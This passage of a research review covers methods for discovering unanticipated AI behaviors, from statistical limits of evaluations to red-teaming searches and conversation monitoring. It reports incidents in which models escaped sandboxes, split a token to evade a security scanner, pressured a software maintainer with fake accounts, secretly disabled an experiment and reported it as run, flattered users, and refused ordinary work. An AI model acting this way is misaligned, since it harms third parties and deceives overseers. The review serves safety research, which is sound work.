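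*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Erik) points out that mechanistic anomaly detection resembles interpretability but doesn't require human understanding. This helps with new behavior because a detector can flag something that has no name, but the reviewer receives only an output and a score.

Some detectors also give a little information about what they flag. Sivaprasad and Fritz's method can highlight the damaged part of a photographed object. When Keenan and colleagues planted two hidden behaviors in one language model, the flagged outputs formed two separate groups, so a reviewer could tell there were two causes. Neither method explains what the anomaly means.

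Keenan and colleagues expect interpretability tools to take over once a detector has flagged a case. For the reasons given earlier, these tools may describe the new behavior as something familiar. The risk is greatest when the output looks ordinary, as the git log command did. A reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false alarms would have good reason to accept the familiar description.

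## Behavioral tests written before the behavior is known

Behavioral evaluations test what a model does, without examining its internals. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that developers base major decisions on them, including whether to release a model and with which safeguards. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

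### How people build an evaluation

Someone building an evaluation first names a fault, such as giving instructions for making a bomb. They then write prompts that might bring it out and a rule for deciding whether a response shows it. A person, a program or another AI model applies the rule to each response, and the score is the share of responses that fail.

This procedure can miss an unanticipated behavior in two ways. The prompts may never elicit it, or they may elicit it but the grading rule may have no category for it. A grader checking for bomb-making instructions would pass a reply that refuses to give them and then urges the user to quit their job.

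The chance that a single trial catches a behavior is q × s, where q is the chance that the prompt elicits it and s is the chance that the grader then counts it as a failure. If a behavior appears in one response in 100 and the grader recognizes a tenth of the cases, one trial in 1,000 catches it. Running more trials helps only if both q and s are above zero.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed evaluations as a way to measure known risks. The company uses them alongside monitoring and adversarial audits. In November 2026, the research organization Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviors, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

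### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model passes all 10,000 trials of a test. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives what statisticians call the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A model with a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000 would fail at least once in more than 95% of 10,000-trial tests.

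In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 360,000 failures a week, but the test results are also consistent with zero. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a week would take 3.6 billion trials without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the grader recognizes every failure. If it recognizes a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(ns), so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the limit to 6 in 10,000. If the grader has no category for the behavior, the test puts no limit on how often the behavior occurs.

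The trials must also be independent. A test with 100 prompts, each answered 100 times, also has 10,000 trials. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a behavior every time, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000, more than three times the limit, but 100 randomly chosen prompts have a 90% chance of including none of the triggers.

The most important assumption in a behavioral test is that its prompts resemble real use. A model that refuses ten thousand requests to explain bomb-making may still often give bad advice about marriage. Even prompts sampled from real conversations become less representative as people find new uses for a model.

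### Estimating the share of unseen behavior

The zero-failure limit applies to one named fault. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind nobody has seen yet, without requiring anyone to name the unseen behavior.

To use it, reviewers sort n transcripts into kinds of behavior and count the kinds that appear exactly once. If that number is N₁, the estimate is

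chance that the next transcript is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

If 40 kinds of behavior each appear once in 10,000 transcripts, the estimated chance that the next transcript shows a new kind is 0.4%. If we set aside each transcript in turn, the other 9,999 lack its kind only when it is the sole example, which happens 40 times. A fresh transcript should have about the same chance of showing a kind not already in the sample.

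At 1.2 billion conversations a week, 0.4% is 4.8 million conversations of kinds absent from the sample. Most of these could be harmless, since the estimate covers all kinds of unusual conversations. They are also unlikely to be all of one kind, because a behavior that made up 0.4% of use would have appeared about 40 times in the sample.

This estimate also requires transcripts that resemble real use and reviewers who notice when a behavior is new. If the judge in the git log example labels the copied bug fix as routine investigation, the exploit isn't counted and the estimate is too low. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort behaviors, and it reaches 100% if they treat every transcript as its own kind.

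### Forecasting rare failures of a named kind

A test that finds no failures can still show how close each prompt came to causing one. A model that refuses a request once may comply if somebody repeats it 10,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behavior. The paper estimates this by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

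Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The forecast assumes that

−log(−log Q(n))

rises in a straight line with log n once n is large, a pattern that the researchers derive from the statistics of extreme values. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set and extend it. In practice, this means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

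For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has one chance in a million of producing the behavior, and the worst in 1,000 has one chance in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. If it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it falls to about 2.67 and then 1.78. A developer could therefore forecast a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000, even if the behavior never occurred during the test.

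Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

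The researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because sampling full responses takes far more compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to these may not match its behavior on open-ended tasks.

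The risk of failure can also add up even when each prompt is very unlikely to cause a failure. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

All of these forecasts need a rule for deciding whether a response shows the behavior, so someone has to name the behavior first. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, so a forecast for billions of conversations would go well beyond what they checked.

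### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People can also know about a fault and still have no test for it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

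OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model's results on the company's standard pre-release evaluations generally looked good, especially on those that tested behavior. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who had talked with the model at length reported that it "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly report sycophancy. In this report's terms, they flagged the behavior without identifying it. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it released the update.

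OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. Testers were uneasy about the model, which suggests that ordinary conversation was enough to elicit the behavior and that the process mainly lacked a rule for grading it.

The user trial had a different weakness, which was that its measures included the same kind of ratings used to train the update. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this signal probably contributed to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A more sycophantic model could therefore do better in the trial, and adding users would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

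OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when quantitative results look good.

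OpenAI also realized how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Sycophancy matters more in such conversations than in coding, so a test set that was representative in 2024 could have understated the harm in 2025.

### How researchers found emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment was much harder to anticipate. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model became misaligned on subjects unrelated to code. Owain Evans, a co-author, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted this.

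Betley describes the discovery in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*. The team wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code could report that it did so. While trying out the fine-tuned model, Betley also asked how aligned it was with human values, without quite knowing why. The model rated itself much lower than the original model rated itself.

A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but it refused. The researchers then asked for its "three thoughts about humans and AIs", and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

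The refusal matters because a request for a napalm recipe is just what a tester might include in a safety evaluation. The model could have scored well on a test made up of such requests. The behavior appeared only in response to a question that didn't ask for anything harmful.

The final wording of the "three thoughts" question produces misaligned answers about 5% of the time. At that rate, ten samples have a 40% chance of including at least one, and 59 samples have a 95% chance. Finding the question was the difficult part, because anyone who already had it could find the behavior with a few dozen samples.

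The team could have missed the effect in several other ways. OpenAI's fine-tuning service initially rejected the training file, so Betley removed the most suspicious examples until it passed, leaving about 6,000. With 2,000, the effect is very weak, and the team would probably have missed it. The researchers could also have published their earlier work without running more experiments.

Betley attributes much of the discovery to luck and suggests that other researchers may have come close to similar effects and missed them. Nobody can estimate from one success how often that happens. Once the behavior had a name, however, researchers could test for it directly, as they did in the experiments on harmful medical advice described earlier.

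### Failures during long tasks

In 2026, OpenAI's evaluations missed behaviors in a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The company observed these behaviors when it gave staff limited access to the model (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model instead followed the challenge's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, should have blocked outside access, but after an hour the model found a vulnerability and posted the results publicly.

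Earlier models had given up at this point, so the behavior was new relative to them. It also took long enough that a half-hour evaluation would have ended while the model was still inside its sandbox.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner.

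The scanner relied on a familiar pattern and did not detect the model's new way of avoiding it. But the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner, so a person reading the full record would have had little trouble understanding what it was doing.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the remaining ones low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out.

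The replay covered only situations that OpenAI had already seen, and the company concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It recommends combining tests with limited releases that it can monitor and reverse.

### What a hacking test revealed by accident

Standard evaluations sometimes expose behavior they weren't designed to measure. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skill by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time.

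Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

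At a rate of 9 in 43, ten runs would have given a 90% chance of seeing at least one such case. A small test would therefore have been enough, as long as the behavior was possible in its environment. The realistic environment also put real people at risk, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

Another AISI hacking test was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own testing systems. AISI reports that this set off a security alert. A score for the task would have shown only that the model failed to solve it.

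Similar incidents can go unnoticed when people check only the score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case, which dated from January, only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

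For months, no one noticed that the tests had elicited the behavior, because a score for completing a hacking task doesn't record whether the target is real. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could later apply a new grading rule to them. Regrading can find behavior that the original scoring had no category for, but not behavior that the original prompts never elicited.

### Models that recognize a test

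Even prompts copied exactly from real use may give unrepresentative results if a model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Knowing that a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how much its behavior changes, or in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 on this point. An audit of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but the report gave little or no estimate of how that awareness affected behavior.

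In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers one environment, but a similar fivefold difference between testing and use would turn a limit of 3 failures in 10,000 under test conditions into about 15 in 10,000 in use.

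Safety evaluations can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

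## Red teaming and open-ended searches for unlisted behaviors

Red teaming searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and uses each result to choose the next attempt, whereas a fixed evaluation uses the same prompts however the model responds. People can red team by hand, but language models now run many of the larger searches.

In every search of this kind, a person or program repeatedly proposes an input, records the model's response, scores it, and revises the input to get a higher score. The loop works by raising what the previous section called q, the chance that a prompt elicits the behavior. Suppose a behavior appears in one response in 100,000 overall, but in one in ten when the prompt is in Chinese and asks for a list. Random testing would need about 100,000 trials to produce one example, while a search that had settled on Chinese prompts asking for lists would need about ten.

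A search guided by a score can settle on prompts that elicit an unlisted behavior only if the score rises when the behavior appears. If the grader doesn't recognize the behavior, the response gets no more credit than an ordinary one. The search may even move away from the behavior as it concentrates on prompts that score well for other reasons. People's expectations can therefore limit a search through its score, as well as through its starting ideas and the judgment of whoever reads the results.

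### Building inputs from scratch

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that many interpretability tools are limited by their need for a dataset. Such a tool shows how a model handles the examples a user provides, so it can't reveal a fault if no example contains the feature that triggers the fault. They proposed using feature synthesis instead, which constructs an input to produce a chosen output.

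In one test, researchers planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier with 1,000 categories. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label any photograph a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, so the classifier could label a photograph containing a fork a cicada. The researchers altered only one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style and about one in 1,500 for each object.

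The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image most responsible for the classifier's answer. Most of these tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even on images that contained a patch trigger.

They then tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new. Most start from the wrong label, such as "cicada", and repeatedly adjust a picture to make the classifier more confident in that label. For each trigger, the researchers made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that worked best. They showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people chose correctly 47% of the time with the best method and 49% when they saw the pictures from all nine.

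Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the best method, 98% of people identified the fork but only 10% identified a strawberry patch. With a closely related method, 69% identified the strawberry and 1% identified the fork. Casper and colleagues explain that each method favors certain kinds of picture and recommend using several together. No method worked consistently on the style triggers, perhaps because several methods build a small patch, while a style changes the whole image.

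Synthesis therefore removes the need for an example of the trigger, but people still had a lot of help in this test. The researchers gave the methods the faulty label, and the eight options included the right answer. They warn that planted triggers are probably easier to find than real faults, because planting creates an unusually strong association.

Casper and colleagues called for similar work on language. A language model has no short list of labels to start from, so later researchers usually begin with a written description of a fault and search for text that produces it.

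### Searching over the properties of prompts

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, an open-ended search for normal behaviors that a model uses in the wrong situation. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, each meant to teach one thing, and a model can learn accidental patterns in them. In the data for Tülu 3, an open model, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding collection. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

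SURF works as follows:

1. The researchers write a rubric that describes a type of fault, such as wrongly contradicting the user, and says when the behavior would be acceptable.
2. A language model writes 360 prompts. Each combines up to five attributes, such as "The query is in Russian", which SURF picks at random in the first round.
3. The target model answers the prompts, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
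4. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores so far and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
5. In the next round, SURF picks attributes in proportion to these weights.

For example, suppose SURF has kept three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 30. If the first two ask for a yes-or-no answer and only the third is about cars, the yes-or-no attribute has a weight of 170 (90 + 80) and the car attribute has a weight of 30. With no other attributes, SURF would pick the yes-or-no attribute 85% of the time. A full search typically runs for 20 rounds. Because a single search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, the researchers usually run 15 searches in parallel, for a total of as many as 108,000 prompts for one rubric and one model.

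The searches found strange failures in commercial models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

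Murray and colleagues examined 75 of the top results from each search. In the search for unwarranted refusals, all 75 were failures for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, compared with 1% for Opus 4.5. The search for needless mathematics found no failures in the three Claude models. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often users would encounter the failures. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

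The failures usually persisted after rewording. The researchers rewrote each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, and failure rates were generally in the tens of percent. But some small changes had large effects. Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts and to "Can 2+5=7?" in none. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for its Claude apps, also greatly reduced the failures.

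The researchers could trace failures in Tülu 3 to its training data. About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer of these examples, or adding examples of true claims, reduced the error.

These failures were new in the sense that nobody had anticipated them. They also show that a new behavior can consist entirely of familiar parts, since models often contradict users or refuse requests, and are often right to. The pairing of prompt and response was unusual, so a tool that only labels the response "refusal" would describe it correctly but miss the problem.

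SURF needed a person to name the general type of fault, here unwarranted contradiction, but nobody had to think of the specific case of correct sums. The attributes came from prompts in Tülu 3's training data, so a property that appears in none of those prompts could not guide the search. SURF also tests only single replies, so it would miss behavior that develops over a conversation.

### Ordinary prompts with unexpected answers

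A search can succeed by finding a prompt that no user would ever type. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring whole categories of prompts, such as queries in Chinese that ask about family roles. One model writes many queries that fit the category, the target model answers them, and another model scores how far each answer violates a chosen principle. The category's score combines these individual scores. A filter measures whether a query openly asks for bad behavior, which helps the search favor answers that would surprise a user.

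The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles, including one that the assistant should not be sexist. Both of their search methods found violations with fewer queries than random sampling did, including some violations the researchers had not anticipated. One model, asked to predict future technology, said that AI would rule humanity, and it was far more likely to say this when the query was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A tester could easily have thought of each property of that query separately and never tried them together. Another model, asked about the disadvantages of Paris, warned of "aggressive migrants".

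Rahn and colleagues used public collections of real queries to train the models that write categories and queries. This keeps the search close to what people ask, but also biases it toward what they asked when the collections were made.

In Transluce's *WeirdChat* project, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran a broader search on six open-weight models for user harm, inappropriate behavior, harmful advice, misinformation and false claims by a model about its own actions. They found more than 1,300 patterns. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a lifeboat dilemma in Russian, and Inkling responded to a question about cleaning grout with a sexual advance. Some patterns appeared in about 1% of responses to the prompts that elicited them, and others appeared consistently.

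The search also exploited mistakes in the scoring. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the researchers note that searches often exploit such gaps, especially when the real behavior is hard to elicit. They had people label the transcripts the search produced, then revised the rubric until the judge agreed with those labels. This corrects a rubric that is too broad, but it helps less with one that is too narrow, because the search is not rewarded for finding transcripts the rubric misses, so people are less likely to see them.

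Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why DeepSeek's model switched to Russian. Language switching doesn't clearly belong to any of the types of harm they listed, but it is obvious to anyone who reads the reply. Some new behaviors are therefore easy to notice once a search produces them, even when nobody can explain them.

### Auditors that start from written scenarios

Searches over single prompts miss behavior that depends on a longer interaction. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has one AI model audit another over many turns. A researcher writes a short seed instruction describing a situation to explore. The auditor model plays the users, invents tools for the target and simulates their results. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, so people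 can read the most worrying transcripts first.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Several models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders when they had broad powers and found evidence of it in a company's files. Anthropic already knew about this behavior from earlier tests. More surprisingly, models sometimes still tried to report a company when researchers made the supposed wrongdoing harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. A test that used only real wrongdoing could have made it look as if the models were mainly trying to prevent harm.

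*Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 seeds and explains how Anthropic's researchers write them. They brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, and include situations that may matter only for future models. They then try out drafts and discard those that seem unlikely to produce useful results. This saves effort, but they could discard a seed whose effect nobody recognizes yet.

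Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users, a familiar fault, but the score could not show what form the deception took. People who read the transcripts found a more specific recurring pattern, in which the model took an action nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned.

More realistic test scenarios don't always expose more misbehavior. After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models said less often that they were being tested. But several models also took less unprompted initiative, apparently because some of them missed opportunities for misbehavior that the researchers had made less obvious. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and Petri's third version can test models with the instructions and software they use in practice.

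Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to look for serious failures in models that act on their own. They imagined a situation, ran it and read the transcripts by hand. In one fictional AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to, then reported that the experiment had run successfully. It did something similar in more than half of 20 trials. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had adjusted the scenario while testing particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's low rate may only mean that nobody has found the scenario that would bring out its version of the behavior.

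The results of *AuditBench* also favored tools that write varied prompts, though its investigator was looking for behaviors that people had planted.

### Why a successful search narrows

An automated attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to try something different once it finds an attack that works. If that attack works 60% of the time and an untried one has a 10% chance, the first has six times the expected reward. The reward doesn't count what the attacker would learn from trying the new one.

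Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing. One model wrote 16 attacks for each harmful goal, a second model responded, and a judge gave each attack a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then made the attacker more likely to write the attacks that scored above their group's average. The second model also trained on successful attacks to learn to refuse them.

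To measure diversity, Tava turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same goal. If d_b(0) is this distance for goal b before training and d_b(u) is the distance after u updates, the share of diversity that remains is

Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

After 24 updates, the three training runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, though in two of them diversity had first risen well above its starting level. Over the same period, the success rate against the original version of the second model rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so anyone who watched only the success rate would have concluded that the search was going well.

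The experiment used one pair of models and 26 test goals, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or goals. It also measured the variety of attacks on goals that people had listed. An attacker could keep all the original variety in its attacks and still never reveal a kind of harm missing from that list.

Other results suggest that success and diversity don't have to conflict. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a trade-off between them in earlier research and treats both as goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an untrained attacker produced slightly more varied successful attacks than the best trained ones. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both, but made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor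 attackers.

### Searching for novelty itself

Researchers can also make novelty the main aim of a search. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, called the scientist, invent tasks for another, the target. The program keeps an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with a few trivial ones. In each round, the scientist sees a random selection from the archive and proposes a new type of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist decides whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them. If so, the target attempts it and the program records the result. The program gives no preference to tasks the target succeeds at, so the search is less likely to repeat itself.

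With GPT-4o as the model that both proposed the tasks and attempted them, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 broad groups. Nobody had listed these tasks beforehand, and each cost about ten cents to create. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three simple arithmetic operations in order. When asked to reverse a sentence, capitalize its words and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't make the replacement.

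People judged 92% of the tasks to be clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic scores (F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, where an overseer would most need a reliable judge.

At the end of the search, about 20% of proposals still counted as new, so the search was far from exhausting the tasks the scientist could propose. Like the estimate of unseen behavior in the previous section, this figure depends on how finely someone sorts the cases. Repeated searches also produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean that every search has the same gaps, particularly when one model both proposes the tasks and attempts them.

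The method also needs no list of faults, which improves on the searches that start from a rubric. But each task still has its own scoring rule. If a model gave the right answer to an arithmetic problem and added a strange remark, a rule that checked only the answer would record a success.

Other methods reduce the need to search for prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behavior. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or have examples that closely resemble the behavior. So far the evidence comes from controlled settings. Goodfire's method of amplifying output differences also makes rare behavior more common, but someone still has to recognize it in the responses.

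### Signs of trouble in real conversations

Users send a model more varied prompts than any team of testers could write. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses users' reactions to find faults. An AI judge looks for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, checks whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused it, and explains what went wrong. OpenAI then groups the explanations into common themes. It uses only conversations from users whose settings allow it.

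The judge can work without a list of faults. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with an Excel macro that deleted entire rows, and the problem became clear only when the user reported losing data. In a third, it ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, though a grader who read any one of those messages would have found little wrong with it.

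To check the method, Sheahan used it to compare three versions of ChatGPT's model from conversations alone. The judges found differences that OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's less casual tone. This is good evidence that the method can find real faults when the judges aren't told what to look for, but it can't show how many unknown faults they missed.

Stronger judges detected problems more accurately. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the still earlier o1. GPT-5's severity estimates were also the closest to those of human experts, followed by o3's and then o1's. The test set contained more misbehavior than real conversations do, so a larger share of the judges' alarms would probably be false in practice.

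The method's main weakness is that it searches for worsening moods, while a user may be perfectly happy with a harmful response. Some people liked being flattered by the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, and the search could easily miss their conversations. In one of Sheahan's own examples, a user asked ChatGPT to improve a message requesting a gift card from someone else, in what looked like a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation only because it mistook the distress in the message for the user's own, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

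A search limited to conversations where moods worsen can miss most violations, even if those conversations are twice as likely to contain one. If moods worsen in 10% of conversations, the search would find at most 18% of violations and skip the other 82%. Worsening moods are useful for deciding what to read first, but a developer would also need to read a sample of conversations that seemed to go well.

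### Sparse autoencoders as a source of hypotheses

*Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. This is almost the opposite of the view in the earlier sections, which gave several reasons to expect these tools to do badly with new behavior.

Their argument depends on whether a person chooses the concept before using the autoencoder. In detection and steering, the person does, and then uses the autoencoder to find that concept in text or make a model express it. Simpler methods often do this better. In one study of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, classifiers fitted to latents did no better than those fitted directly to activations. This makes sense, because an autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information about the text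 than the activation it came from.

Discovery methods produce a concept as their output. Movva and colleagues used this approach to study why people click on some news headlines more than others. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the text, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe what those latents responded to. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or sorting headlines by topic, and people rated them as more helpful.

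Researchers also applied this approach to training data in which people compared models' answers. Surprisingly, they found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that emphasized environmental sustainability. Another group used a closely related method to study how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. Further experiments confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

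Discovery can also succeed despite errors that would ruin a detector. A latent that responds to only half the headlines about protests is a poor detector of protests, but it can still give a researcher the idea that protests matter. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the idea without the autoencoder.

This strongly challenges the claim when "novel" means something that people did not anticipate, but the challenge is weaker for the other senses. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher could not have named the concept that answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar, as "surprise" is to someone who studies headlines, and the model may already represent it. Their examples therefore don't show that an autoencoder can reveal a concept too rare for its dictionary to include.

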